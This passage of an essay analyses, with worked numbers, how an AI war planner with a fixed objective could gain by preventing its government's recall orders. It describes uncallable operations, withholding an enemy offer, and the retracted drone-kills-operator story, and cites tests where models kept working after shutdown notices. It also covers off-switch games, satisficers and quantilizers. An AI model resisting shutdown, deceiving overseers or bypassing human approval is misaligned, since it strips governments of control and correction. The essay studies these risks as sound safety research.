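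The planner is rational only in a limited sense, because it considers the long run only as far as its objective extends. If its objective covers less than a year, a hostile coalition that takes a year to form wouldn't lower its score, although the state would have to live with it. Defensive realists warn that expansion provokes such coalitions, but this risk restrains a short-term planner only when other states react at once, as Britain did in 1914.

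Survival isn't the planner's final goal, which removes one motive for expansion and one reason for caution. A state that wants above all to survive will hesitate to provoke a stronger one over a shipping lane, while a planner scored on keeping the lane open will avoid the provocation only if it makes the lane more likely to close.

Cappelen and colleagues mention a little concern for people in other countries as one reason why states that seek power need not obliterate their rivals. Such concern could also keep a planner from seizing a neutral port. But Cappelen and colleagues think the case for convergence is stronger for an agent in hostile conditions, where others routinely frustrate its goals. They have in mind AI systems that people keep destroying and replacing. A country at war is in hostile conditions too, and the value of a neighbor's harbor may then outweigh a little concern for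 the people who live there.

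## Removing threats to the mission, including orders to stop

The missiles, bases and harbors in the earlier examples all belonged to other countries. But a planner's own government can also keep it from succeeding, most simply by telling it to stop. If a threat to the mission is anything that lowers the chance of success, the threats in the strait are of three kinds:

- **Enemy action**, such as missiles and mines.
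- **Loss of the planner or its communications.** A cyberattack can take the planner offline, and a cut cable can separate it from the fleet.
- **Decisions by its own side.** The government can accept a ceasefire, recall the fleet or change the aim.

Plan B has a 0.10 chance of failure. Suppose 0.06 of that comes from enemy missiles, 0.01 from lost communications, and 0.03 from the chance that the government accepts a deal under which the enemy turns some ships back. Such a deal counts as failure under the original objective. Preventing it would raise the chance of success from 0.90 to 0.93, which is three times the gain from a perfectly reliable communications link and nearly as much as plan C gains by bombing the mainland. If P1 and P2 are literally true, the planner has no reason to treat these threats differently based on who causes them, because it ranks plans by their probability of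 achieving the original objective.

The planner can act on an incentive to prevent orders to stop only if its model of the war includes its own government. In a wargame that simulates two fleets but no government, nobody orders a recall, so no plan can score points by preventing one.

If the model does include the government, even a planner that only recommends could work against a recall without attacking anyone. It could give its top ranking to an operation that nobody can call off once it has begun, or advise giving ship captains standing permission to fire, so that a recall comes too late. It could also leave the enemy's offer out of its briefing. Hiding the offer would be deception, but the other two could reach the top of the list simply because fewer simulated campaigns using them ended in a recall.

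### The drone that attacked its operator

At a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London in May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, described a simulation in which a drone killed its operator (Robinson and Bridgewater, 2023, *Highlights from the RAeS Future Combat Air & Space Capabilities Summit*). The drone had to find and destroy surface-to-air missile sites, with a human making the final decision on each strike. It earned points for destroying sites, but the operator sometimes told it not to strike. "It killed the operator because that person was keeping it from accomplishing its objective," Hamilton said. The trainers then deducted points for killing the operator, so the drone destroyed the communication tower that carried the operator's orders.

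None of this happened. According to Air Force Times' *Air Force official's musings on rogue drone targeting humans go viral* (2023), a spokesperson said on June 2 that the Air Force had run no such simulation and that the story was a thought experiment. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* quotes the notice the society added to its website that day, in which Hamilton admitted he "mis-spoke" and said the thought experiment came from outside the military. He added that the Air Force wouldn't need to run the experiment to realize the outcome was plausible.

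Hamilton is partly right, because a thought experiment can show whether a conclusion follows from its assumptions. Suppose there are ten missile sites worth 10 points each, and the operator forbids three of the strikes. Obeying earns 70 points, while killing the operator and striking all ten sites earns 100. If the trainers deduct 50 points for killing the operator, obeying scores higher, 70 to 50. But destroying the tower that relays the operator's orders still earns 100, because the penalty applies only to killing the operator and the forbidden strikes still earn points.

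The story also assumes that the drone may fire whenever it hasn't received a "no". If every strike requires the operator's approval, the drone can't earn any more points after killing the operator. Requiring approval therefore gives the drone a reason to protect both the operator and the tower, though it may also give the drone a reason to deceive the operator about what is at the site.

A thought experiment can't show how often real training would produce such a drone. The drone could learn this behavior only if the simulation let it shoot at its operator and it happened to try. To find out how often AI systems do such things, people have to run tests. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) discusses tests of this kind, in which some current models kept working after a notice of imminent shutdown.

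### Why a planner might protect its objective

P2 could be true simply because the government changes its mind and nobody enters the new objective. The convergence argument is that a capable planner would resist the new objective, which is a stronger claim.

*AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) uses the example of a superintelligent AI that maximizes paperclips to explain why an AI would keep its goal. If this AI considered whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal, it would judge that goal by how many paperclips it would produce, and reject it. A planner could likewise compare the inspection deal with its own objective by judging which is more likely to get every ship through for 30 days.

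Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, formalized Omohundro's version of this argument. They conclude that giving an agent the ability to modify itself is harmless if and only if the agent foresees the consequences and judges them by its current goals. That is good news for people who gave the agent the right goals, and bad news for a government that wants to change them. (For agents with random desires, Gallow found only a bias toward keeping them.)

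An agent can sometimes achieve its current goals better by changing them. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) gives the example of an agent that changes its goals so that it always honors contracts, because this makes it easier to strike deals. In the strait, the enemy might refuse a truce with a fleet whose planner would resume bombing as soon as that improved its odds. If a trusted truce had a 0.97 probability of keeping the strait open, it would beat all five plans, and the planner would have reason to accept an objective that bound it to the truce.

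Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, deny that instrumental rationality requires agents to preserve their goals. It requires an agent to take suitable means to the goals it has. An agent that abandons a goal no longer has it, so abandoning the goal does not violate this requirement.

A critic in a LessWrong discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* illustrates the dispute with an example in which Marian wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she will lose interest before she finishes unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day. She paints all day without pressing it. On the second day she no longer wants a blue wall, so according to the paper's argument she has never been irrational. The critic replies that she was irrational when she decided not to press the button, because she still wanted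 a blue wall then and knew she wouldn't get one without pressing it.

The critic seems right about Marian, but the claim made by Southan, who joined the discussion, is narrower than it first appears. The paper denies only that abandoning a goal is irrational, and it doesn't predict what an AI will do. Preserving a goal can still be rational, and it usually makes success more likely.

With a planner, the prediction is what matters, and it depends on how the engineers wrote the score. Another participant in the discussion distinguishes two possibilities. In simplified form, they are

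E[V₀(s₁) + V₀(s₂) + …] and E[V₁(s₁) + V₂(s₂) + …]

where sₜ is the state of the world on day t and Vₜ is the agent's goal on that day. An agent using the first formula judges every future day by today's goal, so it has a reason to resist changes. An agent using the second judges each day by whatever goal it has then. It has no reason to keep its present goal, but it would like to switch to one that is very easy to achieve.

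A planner that ranks 30-day campaigns by its current objective is using the first formula, so the timing problem offers little protection. But if the planner assumes that its objective will stay the same all month, it has no reason to plan to resist a change, and it won't prepare for one either.

### When a recall is useful information

So far, the planner has taken its objective as given. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot that tries to do what a human wants without being sure what that is. The robot moves first. It can act immediately and bypass the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. The human knows what the action is worth to her, and if the robot waits, she either allows the action or switches the robot off.

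Suppose the planner assigns a 70% probability to its objective still matching the government's aim. Continuing is worth 10 if the two match and −30 if they don't, and stopping is worth 0.

- Continuing is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−30) = −2.
- Stopping is worth 0.
- Deferring to an informed human is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7.

Deferring is best because the human stops the mission in exactly the cases where continuing would be a mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the robot never loses by deferring to a rational human, and that it gains if it thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. Once continuing looks better than stopping, the gain shrinks as the planner becomes more certain:

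| How sure the planner is | Continuing | Deferring | Gain over the best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | −2 | 7 | 7 |
| 90% | 6 | 9 | 3 |
| 99% | 9.6 | 9.9 | 0.3 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0 |

A planner that is certain its mission is good gains nothing by deferring to a human, and loses something if there is any chance the human will stop a good mission by mistake. We sometimes want a machine to reason this way. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't give the child an off switch. But a planner could apply the same reasoning to an admiral. If the admiral is as likely to stop a good mission as to allow a bad one, a planner that is 99% sure will bypass an admiral it expects to be wrong more than about 3% of the time, while a planner that is 70% sure will defer even to one who is wrong 40% of the time.

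Engineers can't solve this by making the planner as unsure as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that an agent with too little confidence is ineffective. They also find that the loss is greater when the agent has more actions to choose from, and a war planner may have thousands.

A recall differs from other threats to the mission because it gives the planner information about what the government wants. A human orders a recall for a reason connected to what the mission is worth, whereas a missile that hits the planner's servers stops good and bad missions alike. The planner should therefore guard against the missile and obey the recall.

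However, an enemy could forge a recall. With these payoffs, the planner should stop if the chance that the government's aim has changed is above one in four. It should therefore obey a recall that is as likely to be forged as genuine, so an enemy could easily trick it unless it can check with the government.

Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, is less optimistic. He proves that, under a few conditions that look harmless, agents will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of a shutdown button, even when this means giving up something else they value. Thorstad replies that the theorem leaves out the request to shut down. He gives the example of his dog, who would rather eat something disgusting off the ground than leave it, but drops it when asked. A request from a human is evidence that continuing could end very badly, and an agent may also care about respecting what people want.

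Neither consideration restrains a planner that has a fixed objective and no other goals. Whether the ships get through for 30 days doesn't depend on whether the cabinet still wants them to. The planner might infer something about its odds from the recall, for example if the cabinet has learned that enemy reinforcements are coming. But it would only use this to recalculate, and the new plan might be to fight harder.

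### If the government is uninformed or out of reach

The off-switch game assumes that the human answers immediately and that asking has no downside. Suppose instead that the link to the government may fail, and that the planner must stop if it gets no answer. For a planner that is 90% sure, continuing is worth 6 and asking is worth 9 times the chance of an answer, so it should ask only if that chance is above two-thirds. A planner that is 99% sure should ask only if the chance is above 97%.

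A planner with more doubt has more reason to protect the link. At 70%, a working link is worth 7, because without one the planner's best option is to stop. Such a planner would defend the tower that the drone destroyed in Hamilton's story.

The human also has to know enough. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, show that an AI can have reason to bypass a perfectly rational human even when both want exactly the same thing. In their example, an AI is helping someone delete files. Her computer runs either version 1.0 or version 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The AI has code that works on only one of the versions, and only the AI knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

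| | Code for 1.0 | Code for 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the AI always asks the human before running code, she does best to say yes when her computer is version 2.0 and no when it is version 1.0, for an average score of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75 if the AI runs the code for 1.0 without asking and asks only about the code for 2.0, which can crash an older computer.

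Something similar could happen in the strait. The planner sees on radar that enemy boats are leaving harbor, while the cabinet knows from secret talks that some crews intend to surrender. If the planner couldn't explain the radar picture in time, it might ask the cabinet only when a mistake seemed likely to do serious harm, and otherwise act alone.

Garber and colleagues prove that if the AI can pass on everything it has observed, the human can safely make all the decisions. In the file example, this raises the average to 2. But a planner that has followed thousands of radar tracks overnight can't convey all of them in a ten-minute briefing. Garber and colleagues also find cases in which a partial remedy, either giving the human more information or giving the AI less, makes the AI defer less often.

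Neth (2025) argues in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* that an AI might not defer even to a well-informed human, because it might not value learning or, if it does, might not be certain to learn what people actually want. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also acknowledge that their robot can learn about its objective only from the human. If it had another source, it might disable the switch, look for the information there and then decide for itself. A military planner with access to the cabinet's emails could do the same.

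### Fixed and revisable objectives

One way to use these results is to make the planner's objective "what the government currently wants" instead of a 30-day target fixed at the outset. This can change the ranking even before anyone orders a halt. Suppose there is a 20% chance that by day 10 the government will want a negotiated settlement instead. A settlement is achievable with probability 0.90 after plan B but only 0.40 after plan C, which destroys the enemy's command posts and perhaps the people who would have to agree to it. With the fixed objective, C beats B by 0.94 to 0.90. With the revisable one, the totals are

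B: 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.90 = 0.90

C: 0.8 × 0.94 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.832

The planner now stops at the batteries only because the government might change its aim. It would stop there as long as the chance of such a change was above about 7%.

The wording of a revisable objective affects whether a planner will accept an order to stop. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* describes an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favorite color. It defers to people only about the color, so it fights back when they try to shut it down. A planner told to keep the strait open "in whatever way the government prefers" would have the same flaw. It would switch from bombing to convoys on request, but it might resist an order to give up the strait.

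A planner can also succeed by changing what the government wants. If its score depends on the goal in force on day 30, it could send the cabinet pessimistic reports until the cabinet adopts an easier goal. The formula that judges each day by that day's goal has this weakness. Researchers have proposed scoring methods that remove any gain from influencing the order, but an agent scored this way may also have no reason to keep people properly informed.

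A different approach is to make the AI neutral about how long it runs. Thorstad describes work by Cullen and colleagues, who train agents in simple grid games to have no preference between longer and shorter runs. Thorstad objects that such agents perform much worse. If pressing a button would extend the game from two steps to five and let the agent collect more coins, it presses the button only about half the time. The problem is worse for a military planner, because one that is neutral about a recall would also be neutral about the enemy destroying its servers.

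A government could instead make the objective expire every three days unless the cabinet renews it. The planner could then gain at most three days by cutting the link, and nobody would have to write down what the government wants in general. But the enemy could halt the campaign by jamming the link for three days, and a planner that expected this might recommend its most drastic measures in the first three days.

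## Whether a limited war aim limits the means

Keeping one strait open for 30 days is a modest aim, so we might expect a planner pursuing it to produce modest plans. The aim is limited in place, because no other strait counts, and in time, because nothing after day 30 counts. A government could also limit the amount by deciding that 40 merchant ships a day are enough, so that additional ships would not count.

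These limits define success, but they don't restrict what the planner may do to achieve it. Plan E attacks a country that could be a thousand miles away, and it ranks first because that country's missiles end up on the coast. The government could rule out E by banning strikes more than 20 miles from the channel, but that would be a separate restriction. The aim by itself restrains the planner only if it makes P4 false, meaning that stronger measures no longer reduce the risk of failure.

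### Ten paperclips

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argues that giving an AI a limited goal doesn't limit the resources it will use. This applies to an AI asked for a fixed number of paperclips as well as one asked for as many as possible, which would use up everything it can reach. *Superintelligence 12*, an online reading group's guide to part of the book, describes an AI whose only goal is to make ten. When it seems to have made them, it could still have miscounted. Stopping gains it nothing, while another check makes it slightly surer that there are ten, so it keeps checking and building machines to check with. Bostrom calls this "infrastructure profusion".

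Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, recounts a similar example from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky. An AI tasked with proving a mathematical conjecture turns the whole Earth into computers, because leaving any of it to people would lower its chance of finding the proof. Minsky's example involves uncertainty about future success, whereas Bostrom's involves uncertainty about whether the AI has already succeeded. A military planner can face both kinds. The enemy may fire tomorrow, and the planner's minesweepers may have missed a mine yesterday, so the planner has a reason to keep sweeping the channel.

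But extra effort is unlikely to backfire for either of these AIs. Bostrom's argument concerns a superintelligence with a decisive strategic advantage over all other intelligences, according to a summary by IEET, a think tank on emerging technology. A fleet has no such advantage. If a tenth sweep has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a mine that the others missed, but a 1 in 200 chance of getting a minesweeper sunk where it blocks the channel, the planner should stop after nine, because another sweep would make it more certain that there are no mines but make success less likely.

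### How quickly the gains shrink

Now take a plan that fails with probability 0.2, and suppose that each further measure halves the chance of failure, with all reactions included.

| Further measures | Chance of failure | Gain from the latest measure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| 4 | 0.0125 | 0.0125 |
| 5 | 0.00625 | 0.00625 |

P4 is true at every step. After 20 measures the chance of failure is about 1 in 5 million, but a planner that considers only success would still take a twenty-first and continue until it ran out of measures.

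Suppose instead that each measure costs 0.01 in units of success, meaning that the government would accept a chance of success one percentage point lower to avoid it. (How anyone would arrive at that figure is a separate problem.) The fourth measure is worth taking, because it gains 0.0125. The fifth gains only 0.00625, so the planner stops after four. In general, the nth measure is worth taking if

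0.2 / 2ⁿ > cost

This is reassuring about P5, because the planner can badly underestimate the cost and still stop fairly soon. If it counts the cost as 0.001 instead of the true 0.01, it takes seven measures instead of four. If it counts the cost as 0.0001, it takes ten.

The example may understate the problem in a real war. It gives every measure the same cost, whereas in the strait the measures become more drastic, and three extra steps take the planner from destroying the batteries to attacking the supplier. Real gains may also shrink more slowly, and undercounting costs does the most damage when each measure achieves little. If each measure removes only a tenth of the remaining risk, the planner takes seven measures at a cost of 0.01 but 29 at a cost of 0.001.

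A planner can have reason to limit its measures without concern for anyone outside the mission. If each measure has a separate 1% chance of drawing in another country and losing the strait, a planner whose only goal is success will still stop after four.

### What AlphaGo gave up and what it made safe

AlphaGo, a program by the AI company DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016. In Go, players place stones to surround territory, and winning by half a point counts as much as winning by fifty. AlphaGo's aim was therefore limited, since a larger margin added nothing to a win. In May 2017 it beat another leading player, Ke Jie, by half a point. VentureBeat's *Google's AlphaGo barely beat the top Go player because it avoids risks* (2017) quotes DeepMind's founder, Demis Hassabis, explaining that the program tries to maximize its probability of winning, not its margin.

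This led AlphaGo to sacrifice stones. *Challenge Match*, by Fan, Gu and Zhou, describes a fight in the last game against Lee in which AlphaGo let a whole group of its stones die. The move was foolish by human standards, but the program's estimate of its chance of winning barely changed. AlphaGo soon gained a lot elsewhere on the board, and the estimate rose above 70%. The mathematics magazine *Chalkdust* quotes an observation in *Nature* that AlphaGo sometimes lost material because it played for winning positions, while human players tend to play for territory.

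The same aim led AlphaGo to use moves on safety. Later in that game, with its estimated chance of winning at 84%, it played a solid move instead of trying to protect its territory in the center. Fan and colleagues read this as a sign that it rated its position as well ahead. Six moves later its estimate was 86%. Hassabis says that AlphaGo always takes "what it thinks is the most certain path to victory, with less risk".

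Limiting how much a planner aims to gain therefore removes its reason to take more than a win requires, but not its reason to make the win more certain. The safer move in Go often takes less territory, but the safer plans in the strait destroy and occupy more. A planner with an aim like AlphaGo's could still choose E even if it placed no value on surplus territory.

Chalkdust adds that a player who is ahead should avoid risks. By the same logic, a side that is behind should gamble. Suppose that on day 25 the strait is nearly lost, and the planner estimates that the convoys have a 10% chance of saving it and a surprise attack on the enemy's capital has a 30% chance. It will choose the attack, even if failure would be a military disaster, because a disaster and a near miss both score 0.

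### Settling for good enough

A government could also limit how certain the planner has to be, for example by telling it to accept any plan with at least an 85% chance of success. That would make the planner a satisficer, like the states in Waltz's theory.

With that threshold, the planner rejects A and accepts B, C, D and E, so the threshold allows the more moderate plan, B, but doesn't favor it. If the planner picks an acceptable plan at random, it goes beyond the batteries three times in four. As with Turner and Tadepalli's random program, the result depends on how people divide up the options. If the staff listed nine versions of B that hit the batteries in different orders, the random planner would stop at the batteries nine times in 12.

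The planner would do better to choose the mildest plan that reaches 0.85, which is B. But then somebody has to rank the plans by mildness, and that ranking determines which of the qualifying plans is chosen. The threshold matters too. At 0.95 the mildest acceptable plan is D, so a nervous government that insists on 95% certainty has ordered an occupation, perhaps without realizing it. At 0.97 no plan qualifies, and the planner might look for something more extreme than E.

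A planner that starts as a satisficer may also not remain one. In *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011), the AI researcher Stuart Armstrong points out that a satisficer able to rewrite itself can very easily reach its threshold by becoming a maximizer. A maximizer always takes the decision with the highest expected utility, so its expected utility is at least as high as the satisficer's would have been. When the satisficer's own plan for reaching the threshold is complicated, becoming a maximizer is simpler.

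A reader of Armstrong's post supplied a case in which a satisficer can reach its threshold only by becoming a maximizer. Sally is a satisficer who is content with an expected 9 paperclips. She enters a game that starts with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8. If she wins, she can take 9, or refuse them and get 10. A satisficer would take the 9, so her expectation before the toss is 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 9 = 8.5, which is below her threshold. A maximizer would refuse the 9 to get 10, which raises the expectation to 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 10 = 9, so Sally turns herself into a maximizer.

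A planner could raise the same problem without rewriting its own code, by recommending that part of the campaign be handed to a second program with orders to destroy as many launchers as possible. Another reader warns that such a program may carry on unsupervised after the satisficer has met its own goal.

Several replies weaken Armstrong's argument. A satisficer that already has an acceptable option has no reason to change, and option B is acceptable in the strait case. It might also avoid seizing power, which arouses opposition, and instead make modest demands, which people are more likely to grant. These replies are good when a mild plan is available, but if no mild plan reaches the threshold, the planner has to keep searching, and maximizing is an effective way to search.

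Much of the disagreement was about what a satisficer is. One reader contrasted these two scores:

min(E[paperclips], 9) and E[min(paperclips, 9)]

The first score caps the average at nine paperclips, so a 1 in 1,000 chance of 10,000 paperclips, with nothing otherwise, satisfies it because the average is 10. The second caps what each outcome can add at nine, so it gives that gamble only 0.009 and ranks nine certain paperclips above it. But an agent using the second score is still a maximizer, because it seeks the best possible chance of getting nine paperclips. The objective of 40 ships a day also caps what each outcome can add, so it leaves P4 unchanged.

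Another reader proposed a band, so that the agent is satisfied only if it expects more than 8 and fewer than 11 paperclips. Becoming a maximizer would then take it out of the band. In the strait example, a band from 0.85 to 0.92 accepts B and rejects C, D and E because they are too likely to succeed. But the planner could also occupy the coast and then send escorts home until its chance of success fell to 0.90. The band allows this because it only penalizes certainty, which is not why people object to an occupation.

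### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed an agent that avoids extremes by choosing partly at random. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), her "quantilizer" starts from a base distribution, such as the probability that a person would take each action. It ranks the actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction of that distribution. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, calls this fraction q.

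Suppose that staff officers given the strait mission would recommend A 40% of the time, B 40%, C 15%, D 4% and E 1%. A quantilizer with q = 0.5 picks from the half of these recommendations that are most likely to succeed. C, D and E make up 20 percentage points of that half, and B fills the other 30. Dividing each plan's share of those points by 0.5 gives the chance that the quantilizer picks it, which for B is 0.30/0.5 = 0.60.

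The last column of the table applies if attacking the supplier does harm as bad as losing the strait, and the planner's score leaves that harm out.

| q | A | B | C | D | E | Chance of success | Success minus omitted harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (copies the officers) | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.869 | 0.859 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.918 | 0.898 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.951 | 0.851 |
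| 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.965 | −0.035 |

In the bottom row, the planner with q = 0.5 does better than both the officers and the pure maximizer. It never picks a plan more than 1/q times as often as the officers would, so its expected harm is at most 1/q times theirs. A quantilizer based on officers who would never attack the supplier won't attack it either.

Most of the safety therefore comes from the officers, and if an army's staff routinely recommended invasions, a quantilizer based on their recommendations would too. *Embedded Agency* (2019) raises the questions of where a trusted distribution would come from and how to choose the acceptable level of risk. It warns that adjusting that level will seem to improve performance while the risk grows, until the system fails, perhaps suddenly. In the table, success rises every time q falls, so a navy that tracked only success would keep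 lowering q until the planner always attacked the supplier.

MIRI reports Taylor's finding that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. This could happen through daily replanning. If the planner makes a new draw every morning with q = 0.5, its chance of picking E at least once in 30 days is 1 − 0.98³⁰, or about 45%. Drawing once and keeping to the result would be much safer.

Quantilizers partly avoid Armstrong's objection that maximizing is a good way to satisfice. Maximizing is not necessarily a good way to quantilize, because people rarely hand their decisions to a maximizer and a quantilizer seldom takes actions that are rare among people. *Embedded Agency* expresses less confidence in this answer, since a quantilizer has no special reason to keep quantilizing when it improves itself or builds another agent. MIRI's answer also depends on such delegation staying rare. Once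 officers routinely delegate to optimizing software, a quantilizer that imitates them will do so as well.

Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks in which the score differed from what the designer wanted. In one, the designer wanted a robot to hop forward, but the score rewarded leaning forward, and a program that maximized the score leaned until it fell over. By the designer's standard, the quantilizers beat the maximizers on all three tasks. Imitating the human demonstrations worked somewhat better still on two of them, but on the hopping task the strictest quantilizer, with q = 0.01, clearly beat imitation. These small tests are very different from war, but they suggest that a navy should check whether a quantilizer beats software that copies good officers.

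Quantilizing has the best mathematical guarantee if the score overstates how good the actions are, for example by leaving out civilian deaths. If the score leaves out benefits instead, Carey shows that either imitation or maximization has the better guarantee. A score that counts only open shipping leaves out both civilian deaths and some benefits, since stopping at the batteries might also preserve a government that can sign a peace.

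### Deadlines

Gallow's milk-delivering AI has no reason to gather resources, because its order is to bring the milk as soon as possible. But that order sets no deadline, so after delivering the milk, the AI could start checking that it really was milk, like the AI with the ten paperclips. An order to deliver the milk within ten minutes gives the AI no reason to keep checking after that, because nothing it does then can change whether it succeeded.

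*Superintelligence 12* argues that short time horizons reduce the value of long-term investments compared with working directly on the problem. Suppose the government needs the strait open for only 10 days, and that plan B's 0.10 chance of failure is spread evenly over the original 30. B's chance of failure over 10 days is about 0.033, so stronger measures can remove much less risk.

Some of these measures can't reduce the threat to ships before a short mission ends. If occupying the coast takes ten days, it can protect ships for the last 20 days of a 30-day mission but does nothing for one that ends by day ten. Attacking the enemy's supplier doesn't help the shorter mission either if the next shipment is two weeks away. Capturing a neutral port would leave the fleet 40 escort-days worse off at the end of the shorter mission if the port took until day 20 to make up for the escort-days used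 to capture it.

Bombing the mainland is different because it works at once, while other countries may take time to react. In the earlier example with a neighboring great power, C had a 0.852 chance of success over 30 days and lost to B's 0.90, because the great power might join the war. If the great power needs 15 days to move its forces, it arrives too late to affect a 10-day mission. If C's original 0.06 chance of failure is also spread evenly over the 30 days, C fails with probability 0.02 over 10 days and beats B. Shortening the mission therefore makes the planner choose the more violent plan, and the government may be at war with a great power on day 15.

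A short horizon removes the incentive to conquer territory if holding it would bring benefits only after the deadline. But it rewards a fast first strike if the strike works before the deadline and the consequences come after it. The incentive to strike first is strongest when both sides' missiles are exposed, as with Schelling's gunfighters.

A short mission also leaves no time to start with the batteries and decide on day 10 whether the mainland bases need bombing too.

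Deadlines also make whatever the fleet has left at the end worthless to the planner. It would fire the last missile on the final day to raise the chance of success by one in a million, even if that left the fleet defenseless the next morning.

A government can counter this by setting a recurring objective, for example by asking for the strait to be open in each of the next 12 months. Reprisals and ammunition shortages would then lower the planner's score in later months, giving it a reason to avoid them. But a year is also long enough for the benefits of capturing the neutral port to exceed the resources used many times over, provided there is no unrest in the town.

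## Whether costs, rules and human approval limit the means

A planner's score can also include costs. Suppose the government gives each of the five plans a cost, again in units of success, and subtracts it from the plan's chance of success to get a net value.

| Plan | Chance of success | Cost | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: escorts | 0.80 | 0 | 0.80 |
| B: batteries | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.88 |
| C: mainland command posts and bases | 0.94 | 0.10 | 0.84 |
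| D: occupy the coast | 0.96 | 0.25 | 0.71 |
| E: strike the supplier | 0.965 | 0.40 | 0.565 |

B now comes first, and E drops to last. The planner stops at the batteries without needing a threshold or a deadline.

The costs don't have to be exact. B stays ahead as long as the planner counts more than half of each one's true size. At half, B and C tie at 0.89. E comes first only if the planner counts less than about 3%.

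Leaving out one kind of cost altogether is riskier than reducing every cost by the same proportion, because it favors some plans over others. Suppose the batteries stand on empty headlands, so plan B kills hardly any civilians, while civilian deaths make up 0.05 of C's cost, 0.10 of D's and 0.15 of E's. If the score omits those deaths, C gets 0.89 and B gets 0.88, so the planner chooses C and bombs the mainland. The omission removes about two-fifths of all the costs in the table, but if every plan's cost had been cut by two-fifths, B would still have scored highest.

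### Who sets the weights

A naval staff can estimate how many ships each plan would lose, and diplomats can say which allies would object. But the 0.40 for a war with the supplier is a political judgment that usually only a president or a cabinet has the authority to make. Nobody consults the people who live on the enemy's coast, though they have at least as much at stake.

The weights also depend on how much the strait matters. If half the country's oil starts to come through it, success is worth more and every cost matters less by comparison. Once the strait is worth more than twice as much as before, C scores higher than B. The planner isn't making an error by switching to C, since Clausewitz would say a more valuable aim deserves more effort.

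One way to find the weights is to ask the cabinet to compare plans. If it would rather stop at the batteries than bomb the mainland, C's penalty must be at least 0.04 larger than B's. But by then the cabinet has already chosen between those two plans, so the weights are useful only if they also rank plans sensibly when the cabinet has never seen them.

Army researchers have run into a version of this problem with COA-GPT, an experimental planning tool. In the U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning*, one of them calls communicating intent clearly to machines a major scientific hurdle. Leaders can direct the tool by drawing on a shared map. They can draw a line to mark where troops shouldn't go, but a line can't show how many percentage points of the chance of success they would give up to spare a hospital.

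### The decision to stop in 1991

In the Gulf War, political leaders gave costs enough weight to end a campaign that was going very well. Iraq occupied Kuwait in August 1990, and the UN Security Council authorized a US-led coalition to drive it out. After more than five weeks of bombing, the coalition began its ground offensive on February 24, 1991. It freed Kuwait and routed much of the Iraqi army before President George H. W. Bush called a halt after 100 hours of ground fighting.

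Another day or two of fighting might have trapped the divisions of the Republican Guard, Iraq's best troops, that were escaping north, and an advance on Baghdad might have removed Saddam Hussein. Bush and his national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, wrote in their 1998 memoir, *A World Transformed*, that they didn't go to Baghdad because they expected the Arab members to desert the coalition, they would have exceeded the UN mandate, and the United States would have had to occupy and govern Iraq with no clear way out.

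How well the case fits P5 depends on the aim. If the aim was only to free Kuwait, a pure maximizer might also have stopped, because by February 28 there was little left to gain. But Bush also wanted security and stability in the Gulf. For that aim, costs made the difference between stopping and continuing, because a surviving Republican Guard remained a real risk.

Stopping also had bad consequences. In March, Iraqis in the south and in the Kurdish north rose against Saddam, after Bush had publicly encouraged Iraqis to force him out. Surviving Guard units helped crush the revolts, and the regime killed tens of thousands of people. A score that deducts only for what the planner's own forces do would leave those deaths out. American aircraft then patrolled Iraqi skies for 12 years, until the United States invaded in 2003 and took on the occupation that Bush and Scowcroft had feared. People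 still argue about whether they weighed the consequences correctly in 1991, but their forecast of what an occupation would involve looks accurate.

### How doctrine bounds a plan

Bush made his decision when the army was already in the field, but military staffs try to settle such limits earlier. According to the *JP 5-0 Executive Summary*, which condenses the main US manual on joint planning (planning for several services at once), planners give the president and the secretary of defense options and advice. They also translate national guidance into activities that should bring about a military "end state". The *Campaign Planning Primer* (2010) lists working out the operation's limits as a step in mission analysis.

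| Term | Meaning | Example for the strait |
|---|---|---|
| End state | The conditions that must hold for the military to have done its job | Ships pass without coming under fire |
| Termination criteria | Standards, approved by national leaders, that forces must meet before the operation can end | 30 days without a closure |
| Constraint | Something the force must do | Escort neutral ships as well |
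| Restraint | Something the force must not do | Bomb nothing on the mainland except the batteries |
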